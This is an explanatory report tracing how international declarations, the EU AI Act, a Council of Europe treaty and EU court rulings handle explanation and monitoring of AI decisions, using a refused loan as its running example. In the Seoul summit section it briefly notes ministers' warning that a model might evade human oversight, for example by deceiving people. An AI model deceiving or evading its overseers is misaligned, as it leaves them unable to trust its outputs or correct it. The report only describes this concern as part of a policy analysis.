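# Explanation and monitoring requirements for high-stakes AI since the Bletchley Declaration

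## What the Bletchley Declaration says about explanation and monitoring

The Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) by 28 countries and the European Union. The British government released it on 1 November 2023, the opening day of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both agreed to it (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia also agreed, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

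In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". In practice, this calls for people to be able to explain an AI system's decisions and to monitor the system once it is in use. Both needs arise from the way most current systems work. A bank's loan-scoring software, for example, derives a model from the records of past borrowers instead of following rules written by a programmer. That model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody at the bank can follow. It may also start to go wrong without anyone changing it, because new applicants no longer resemble the people in the records.

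Both demands have a place in the Declaration. They stand in different passages, though, and they concern different systems.

### Two passages

The Bletchley Declaration mentions explainability in its discussion of AI in daily life. It notes that AI systems are already used in "housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility, and justice", and that AI poses significant risks in these areas. It then welcomes "the recognition that" a list of matters "needs to be addressed". The list includes "transparency and explainability", as well as "appropriate human oversight", which means arrangements that let a person understand, override or stop a system.

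In that sentence, the governments welcome the recognition that the subject needs attention, but nobody promises to explain anything. The paragraph ends more firmly, with the governments affirming "the necessity and urgency" of addressing all these issues. They do not specify who should address them or how anyone could tell whether they had done so.

The Bletchley Declaration addresses monitoring several paragraphs later, in discussing "frontier" AI, which chiefly means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the time. The governments place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of such models. They also encourage everyone involved to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" potentially harmful capabilities and their effects.

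The transparency concerns plans, so a developer that published a monitoring plan but never published any findings would have done roughly what the governments encouraged. The monitoring concerns dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack. The passage does not cover whether a hospital's diagnostic tool has become less accurate since the hospital bought it. The closest the governments come to addressing this is a general remark that safety matters "across the AI lifecycle".

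The Bletchley Declaration mentions explainability in its passage about jobs and courts and monitoring in its passage about frontier models, but neither passage mentions both. One would expect explainability in the frontier passage too, since the governments' stated reason for worrying about these models is that their capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, also treated explainability and monitoring as separate matters. He welcomed the call for developers to be open about their plans to monitor harmful capabilities, but found that the safety policies leading companies had just released lacked key detail. He raised explainability, along with fairness and privacy, as a concern about the huge range of AI systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable people. He warned that attention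 to frontier AI must not come at the expense of work on those harms.

### What the text commits anyone to

The Bletchley Declaration says very little about explanation and monitoring. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", but they set no deadline for either, create no body to check on them, and attach no penalty to failure. They accept that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they ask one another to consider the value of proportionate, pro-innovation regulation. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week later, the British government called the Declaration a landmark but described its achievement as "an initial, mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks. The Indian news site Firstpost observed that the text lacked firm commitments and concrete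 measures, but thought this understandable in a first attempt.

The summit's more concrete results lay outside the Declaration. According to the UK Parliament statement, governments and leading companies agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to do such testing and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science.

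The Declaration explains what it means by frontier AI, but it does not define transparency, explainability or monitoring, or supply a test for any of them. A bank that sends a rejected applicant two vague lines and a bank that sends her a careful account of its reasons could both claim to honour the Declaration, and the text gives no basis for rejecting either claim. For definitions, readers have to go to the documents from which the Declaration took these terms.

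### Where the vocabulary came from

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 36 members, adopted what it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Principle 1.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is headed "Transparency and explainability", a phrase the governments later used at Bletchley. The Japan Times (2019) noted that June that China and Russia had not signed up to the OECD principles. But both belonged to the G20, whose leaders met in Osaka the same month and welcomed principles that borrowed from the OECD's. China was therefore already familiar with the vocabulary by 2023.

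Under the G20 version (reproduced in World and Japan Database, 2019), people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. In 2024, six months after Bletchley, the OECD revised its own principle. The revised principle extends plain information about factors and logic to everyone a system affects, adversely or not, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should still get information that enables them to do so, though the clause no longer specifies what that information is.

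The OECD's accompanying guidance, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, comes closest to defining the two terms. Transparency means first disclosing that AI is in use, and second enabling people to understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates. It does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. Explainability means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. The OECD warns that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a set small enough for humans to understand. It may also harm privacy or security, and may burden small firms the most.

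The second source is a set of European guidelines for trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019 by an independent expert group that the European Commission had set up (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The group describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) quotes the group's four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". The group derived a broad transparency requirement from explicability. The passage quoted in PANELFIT's *Transparency* applies it to the data, the system and the business model.

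In a March 2023 White Paper, the UK government, which hosted the summit, gave its regulators five principles to interpret within their own fields. One was "Appropriate transparency and explainability".

Governments have agreed on a phrase without agreeing on rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, which compares AI rules across the world, found that governments share the concerns behind the principle but choose different requirements to address them.

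### Explanation and its neighbours: a refused loan

Writers in the field use these words loosely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* counts knowing how and why a model behaved as it did as part of transparency. ITI, a trade association of technology companies, uses "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability and disclosure. Such broad usage blurs a difference that matters a lot to the people these systems affect.

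Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A computer model gives her application a low score, and the bank turns her down.

**Transparency**, in the narrower and more useful sense, is disclosure of a system's purpose, data, limits and error rate. A bank could publish all of this on its website before a customer applied for a loan, and she would still not know why it refused her. An **explanation** is information that lets a particular person understand why a system produced an output, or what part that output played in a decision. The bank gives her one if it tells her that a short employment record and two missed payments lowered her score, and that its staff refuse every application below a fixed score. The second detail matters because a score that settles the decision calls for a different explanation from one that a loan officer only glances at, even if the model does exactly the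 same calculation in both cases.

How hard this is for the bank depends on its model. An **interpretable model** is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. For example, a lender might use a table that adds points for years in a job and subtracts points for missed payments, and the applicant could check the sum herself. If the bank's model is too complicated for that, the bank needs a **post hoc explanation**, an account of the model's decision that a separate program computes afterwards.

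Such an account can be wrong. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. For example, the bank's letter might cite her employment record when the model relied mostly on her postcode. The letter is clear and plausible, and nothing in it would alert her to the error, so she might stay another year in a job she dislikes before applying again. The OECD's principle presupposes faithfulness, because it concerns the factors that "led to" a decision, but it includes no way to check for it. An interpretable model makes checking much easier but does not guarantee an honest letter, because a bank can misreport a points table too.

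### Four audiences

What counts as a good explanation depends heavily on who is asking. ITI lists well over a dozen parties with a stake in an AI system, including users, data subjects, auditors, regulators and developers. Four audiences are enough to show how much their needs differ.

The affected person, here the applicant, has received a single refusal and wants to know what she can do about it. A few true sentences may be enough if they identify something she can contest or change.

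The loan officer, a professional user, sees the score before the bank decides and has to judge whether to rely on it in this case. Knowing that the model does badly with self-employed applicants may help her more than a list of the factors behind one score.

An auditor or regulator has little use for either. If the bank refuses people from one district more often than similar people elsewhere, the pattern shows only across thousands of files, not in any individual letter. A regulator also needs to test the bank's account of its model, which requires access to records and documents that the bank would not give a customer. The OECD's exclusion of source code from transparency seems sensible for applicants but less so for auditors.

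Developers want to find and fix faults, so a page of raw figures can suit them well, even one that would confuse other readers, as long as it is faithful.

An explanation that suits an applicant can fail a developer, and the reverse is also true. A short letter to the applicant leaves out most of what the developer needs, and the developer's figures don't explain anything to the applicant. The OECD defines explainability with affected people in mind. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't name an audience for explainability or for developers' disclosures about monitoring.

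### The EU AI Act: roles, classes and dates

The European Union has gone furthest in turning this vocabulary into legal duties. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the Union opted for binding rules. The resulting AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties fall on two parties, providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. If a software firm sells a scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model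 for its own use is both. The article defines dozens of other terms, but not "affected person".

A provider's post-market monitoring system is defined as everything the provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, in order to identify any need for immediate correction. This involves much more than disclosing a plan.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two classes. The first covers the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these uses also include assessing creditworthiness, as in the case of the refused loan. The second covers products already subject to the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, where the AI system is either the product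 itself or a safety component of it.

These duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the main duties of their suppliers and users. Much of the rest of the Act already applies, including a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

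The amendment also narrowed the product class. A system that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component just because it is part of a regulated product, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery now falls under a separate regime.

Further delay is possible, but the law does not provide for it. The new dates still stood as of 20 November 2026, and The Legal 500 stressed that they do not depend on whether the standards are available. By October, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reported only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

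Under the amended transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that puts its scoring model into service in November 2027 and does not change the design afterwards would stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it uses that model.

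## How later summits and international agreements treated the two demands

Since Bletchley, governments have agreed joint texts on AI at summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Explainability appears in one of the Seoul texts but in none that governments agreed at later summits. Monitoring received somewhat more support, mainly because companies promised to do it. Outside the summits, a Council of Europe treaty and a G7 reporting scheme at least specify who should account for their conduct and to whom.

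### Seoul: explainability joins the safety passage

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) on 21 May 2024. The declaration acknowledges the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, but does not mention transparency, explainability or human oversight. An annex on safety science lists "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps governments may take together. This comes closer to the hospital's problem than anything in the Bletchley text, because a diagnostic tool that has gone wrong can cause harm whether or not it is a frontier model.

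Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement, which includes "transparency, interpretability and explainability" among the principles for AI safety and security, along with "meaningful human oversight". At Bletchley, governments had asked only for "appropriate" oversight. A clerk who approves hundreds of scores an hour might be appropriate oversight for a low-stakes system but would be hard to call meaningful oversight. The ministers did not define interpretability, a term researchers use both for models simple enough to follow and for the study of what happens inside more complex ones.

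The placement of these words matters more than the additions. The Bletchley Declaration confined explainability to its passage on jobs and courts. The Seoul ministers put it under safety, in a paragraph that covers "current and frontier AI models or systems". They also warned that a model might have a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people. Anyone overseeing such a model cannot simply trust its outputs and needs another way to find out what it is doing.

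The ministers still created no duty to explain anything. Their most specific plan was to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. China had agreed to the Bletchley text but is on neither Seoul list.

### What sixteen companies promised

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, although China's government did not endorse the Seoul texts.

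Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The company would assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach", and would keep checking that its safeguards were adequate. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

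The Seoul companies improved on Bletchley by promising "public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments, so publishing a plan would no longer be enough. But they may withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgement itself. It should share what it withholds with trusted parties such as its home government, but only "as appropriate".

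The companies also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. These explanations concern company policy, and nothing in the commitments would help a refused loan applicant understand the decision, or even help a researcher find out why a model gave a particular answer.

Companies followed through unevenly. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the model evaluation organisation METR, three of the sixteen signatories already had detailed policies before Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a later edition, METR found capability thresholds, on which the rest of the scheme depends, in nine companies' policies. Eight of these companies were original signatories, so half of the original sixteen were not among the nine.

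The commitments name no body to check compliance and set no penalty for breach. There was already some reason to doubt compliance in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their models before release, and cited a Politico report from late April that three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Asked about mandatory rules, the British government called the new commitments "a historic first". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

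### Paris and New Delhi: the words disappear

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives the full statement. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and undertook to "continue the work on AI transparency", without specifying what that work was. They did not mention explainability or human oversight. They noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not take up the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to discuss. They proposed new observatories to track AI's effect on energy use and jobs. Both effects are worth studying, but tracking them is different from monitoring individual AI systems for faults, such as a recruitment model that starts rejecting qualified people.

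China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Counts of signatory countries range from 58 in Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) to 61 in Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025).

A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and Britain rejoined the signatories, who also included China, Russia and Iran. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) put the number of countries at 86 when the text came out.

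The New Delhi declaration contains very little on explanation or monitoring. It does not use the words "transparency", "explainability", "oversight" or "monitoring". Its passage on trust recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. Its closest thing to a practical tool is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, software and good practice that anyone can adapt. A hospital might find a monitoring method there, but no government promised to require hospitals to consult it.

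| Text | US | UK | China | Transparency | Explainability | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

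*The first three columns show who agreed to each text, and the last three show whether the text names the subject. The Seoul leaders' row leaves out the annex.*

The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Neither explanation nor monitoring is a priority in itself, though the second priority could cover both. The Swiss newspaper Blick reports, in *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, that Switzerland will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, to save money, and wants the summit to produce concrete projects and shared roadmaps. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti has spoken of building stable processes for international dialogue, according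 to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such processes could matter more than the wording of another declaration, because each host has so far been free to drop whatever the previous one started.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, whose members include Britain, Norway and Ukraine. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe may join the treaty.

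The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 8 obliges each party to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and the risk. Article 14, on remedies, is the most useful to an affected person and covers AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. Parties must ensure that relevant information about these systems is documented, available to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Article 16 adds a duty to manage risks, which includes monitoring for harm to human rights.

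A court or regulator could apply the test of whether an explanation gives someone enough information to contest a decision. A letter telling a loan applicant only that she "did not meet our criteria" fails that test. However, the treaty does not settle how detailed the letter must be, and it ties remedies to human rights violations, which not every bad lending decision involves. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

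The treaty may not cover the bank at all. Its principles apply directly to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other private organisations, each country chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the choices made so far. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so much of the treaty's effect on a private bank's scoring model would depend on the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed to December 2027.

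Within two years of joining the treaty, and periodically after that, each country's government must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done to carry out the treaty. If it fails to report, the other parties can raise the matter in the conference or negotiate, but the treaty provides no fine and creates no court. Companies and the people affected do not report to the conference, and those people must use whatever complaint procedure their own country provides.

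No country owes a report yet because the treaty is not in force. On 23 October 2026, about two years after the treaty opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months (according to the Council of Europe's notice that Canada and Japan had signed). The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU.

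The treaty may have some influence in the meantime. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis published by Cambridge, argues that the treaty's principles, including transparency and oversight, can guide the development of human rights standards. That is plausible, but it would be a slow way for someone refused a loan to get an explanation.

### Reports that nobody verifies

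The G7's Hiroshima Process produced an International Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). "Monitor" here means tracking how companies apply the code, not watching how a deployed model behaves.

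The OECD launched the resulting questionnaire in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations answer questions based on the code's eleven actions, on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* also lists transparency and the authentication of AI-generated content among the topics. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names thirteen companies that pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

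The OECD publishes each developer's answers in full under the developer's name. It states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports, and that each organisation is solely responsible for its own. If a company falsely claims to track incidents after release, that claim will appear on the website alongside the true ones. Being on the list of participants is not an endorsement, and because participation is voluntary, a company that sends nothing faces no consequence beyond losing its place on the list.

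Nineteen organisations reported at first, and the OECD counts 25 reports from the initial round. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, recommended firmer guidance, so that readers could compare reports, and more openness about auditing, so that they could distinguish what a company has done from what it intends to do. The OECD (2026) launched a revised version on 2 June 2026. It invited organisations to update their reports every year, and to file by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. Yearly reports would let readers notice when a promise in one year's report is missing from the next, a modest check that the summit declarations do not provide.

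### What the scientific report found

The scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley has become a series. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI. An advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU supported them, but the experts had full control over the content.

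Their conclusions are discouraging on explanation. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, they found that new capabilities are unpredictable, that researchers know too little about how the models work, and that commercial incentives discourage companies from being transparent. The first two findings repeat what governments wrote about frontier models at Bletchley, after more than two years of further research. They also make monitoring more important. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, tests before release cannot settle whether it is safe, so monitoring has to continue after release.

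Monitoring has progressed more than explanation. An interim update from November 2025, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported better techniques for monitoring what models produce. These techniques do not amount to progress on explanation, because a filter can catch a dangerous answer without showing why the model produced it.

The 2026 report also has early findings relevant to human oversight, according to Heise online. They concern "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's results without enough scrutiny, even when other information contradicts them. An overseer with this bias satisfies the wording of every summit text but may catch very few errors. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* (2026) points out that the experts made no specific policy recommendations, leaving governments to decide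 how to respond.

### Did the summits lose force?

Critics think the summits drifted from safety towards growth and gave up what little control they had. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week in New Delhi "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. The wording of the summit texts supports the critics, since explainability and human oversight had disappeared by Paris and transparency by New Delhi. The New Delhi text was probably acceptable to 90 countries because it required nothing of them.

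Still, Bletchley's sentence on explainability bound nobody, so later summit texts had no binding force to lose. A defender of the summits would point to what governments and companies set up around them. Britain's AI Safety Institute dates from Bletchley, and the Seoul ministers planned for such institutes to share evaluation data and develop testing guidelines together. The scientific report has reached its second full edition. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which three companies had begun, and gave it enough structure for a legislator to copy. California has since required large frontier developers by law to publish such a framework.

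The defence is convincing for the monitoring of frontier models, but much less so for explanation. None of these institutes, reports or commitments gives an affected person reasons for a decision or a loan officer grounds to doubt a score. Among international texts, the Council of Europe's treaty comes closest, but it grew out of human rights law and drew little from the summits. Until more countries ratify it, a person who wants to know why a system counted against her has to rely on national or EU law.

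## What a person affected by an AI decision is entitled to be told

Two general rights in European Union law may help a person who wants to know why an automated system counted against her. The older one is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions made with little or no human involvement, and the EU's highest court has made it fairly demanding. The newer one, Article 86 of the AI Act, also covers decisions in which a human has the last word, but it is debatable whether anyone can use it yet.

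### Decisions that a machine takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

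Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) apply these rules to lending in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, an expert opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. They think lenders can rely on the second exception, because national credit laws based on EU directives already govern creditworthiness checks. A bank may therefore let a model refuse applications without human involvement, but it must still let the applicant bring in a member of staff, give her side and contest the decision.

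It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but Article 22 does not expressly require anyone to give them. Article 15 lets people find out what an organisation does with their data. Where Article 22 covers the decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, meaning whoever determines why and how to process the data, must provide this information.

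Scholars disagreed for years about whether this phrase required a controller only to describe how its system worked in general, which this report calls transparency, or to explain the particular result. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, judged that the second, broader view now had more support. It cited Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought people should be told both the method of calculation and the reasons for the result.

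The word "solely" caused more trouble. Suppose a bank buys a credit score from an agency, and an employee signs the refusal. The agency could argue that it only produced a number and made no decision, while the bank could argue that a human made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the first argument after a bank refused someone a loan based on its score.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court rejected the view of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it had not taken the decision itself. Under that view, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and the bank could not have given a proper one because it did not know how SCHUFA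 had calculated the score. The ruling places the duty to explain on the agency, which has that information.

The SCHUFA ruling also changed when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, lawyers had long accepted that human review counts only if the reviewer has the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But many also thought that a genuine look at each case was enough. That view overlooked automation bias, since a reviewer can look at every file and still agree with the score every time. After SCHUFA, it matters how far the outcome depends on the score. A lender is probably within Article 22 if it follows a low score in nearly every case, even if a person signs the letters, and probably outside it if it treats the score as one document among several, though no percentage marks the boundary.

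### The €10 phone contract

The SCHUFA judgment was clearer about who owes an explanation than about what the explanation must contain. The Court addressed the content fourteen months later, in a dispute over a very small sum.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it declined to explain, citing trade secrets among other reasons. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved or, at the very least, failing to explain adequately why it could not.

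The customer then asked another court to enforce that decision. That court did not know what it should order Dun & Bradstreet to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the judgment.

The controller must set out the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see which of her personal data it used, and how. The word "actually" rules out a general account of how credit scoring works, because that would not explain her score. It also rules out a letter that misreports what the model relied on, because the controller did not apply the principle the letter describes. The judgment in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement, though the person still cannot check it from the letter.

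According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, merely communicating an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough, so a company cannot meet its duty to explain a decision by doing only that. A customer who receives several pages of formulas cannot work out what happened to her application, even if the algorithm is the most faithful account available. For the same reason, she cannot generally insist on the source code to get a proper explanation.

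The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation (a later section covers how these are calculated). For example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell the customer that she would have passed with two more years at her current address, or without one unpaid bill on her record. If the bill was never hers, she would then know what to dispute. The Court did not require this method in every case, so a company that explains the decision clearly in another way may still comply.

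The judgment is firmest on trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out any national provision that, as a rule, denies access where it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court can still decide in the company's favour, but it will have seen the secret and can check the explanation against the model, which the customer cannot do.

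The Court interpreted the GDPR and left the Austrian court to decide the customer's case, as it does whenever a national court refers a question. Its interpretation binds other national courts that face the same issue, so the ruling applies well beyond phone contracts. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the federation of European consumer organisations, describes the result as "a genuine right to an explanation". It stresses that the Court intended this right to let people use their other rights. To contest a decision, for example, a person needs enough detail to see what was wrong with it.

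### Article 86, element by element

The GDPR right leaves out decisions that use no personal data and most cases in which a human makes the real decision. Article 86 of the AI Act was meant to go further. The European Commission's proposal did not include it. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission trusted that testing, risk management and human oversight would prevent most harm, and that documentation would help people obtain redress for the rest. The European Parliament added the right in June 2023. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it, strictly speaking, the only right the Act gives affected persons. Wendehorst is not neutral on its merits, since an earlier report of hers proposed such rights and, by the pair's own account, at least indirectly prompted Article 86.

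The text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, packs several conditions into one long sentence.

"Any affected person subject to a decision" may ask for an explanation. Most of the listed uses concern individuals, such as job applicants, pupils, borrowers and asylum seekers.

**Whom to ask.** The person affected sends the request to the deployer that took the decision. An applicant rejected with the help of ranking software writes to the employer, which she can easily identify, and has no claim under Article 86 against the software's maker. This works less well where one company calculates a score and another acts on it, as in Austria. The phone operator there took the decision, but it could argue that it had only bought a result and had never used the AI system itself.

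**Which systems.** Article 86 covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except safety components in critical infrastructure. The listed uses include software that sorts job applications, marks exams, monitors pupils for cheating, assesses creditworthiness, prices life and health insurance, or ranks emergency calls, and systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. Tools that detect financial fraud fall outside the credit category, and AI in regulated products falls outside Article 86 unless it also has a listed use. So a patient whose hospital relied on a faulty diagnostic device would usually have no claim under this article.

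A further exclusion is more disputed. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a listed use does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. AlgoSoc worried that companies would claim this exemption too readily and so avoid explaining anything. Most commentators still think the exemption limits Article 86, because that article requires a "high-risk AI system". Wendehorst and Dorffner propose a sensible compromise under which the right to an explanation does not arise if the provider's system is exempt from the start, but an employer using a high-risk system cannot avoid explaining a decision by claiming that it used the system only for preparatory work. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

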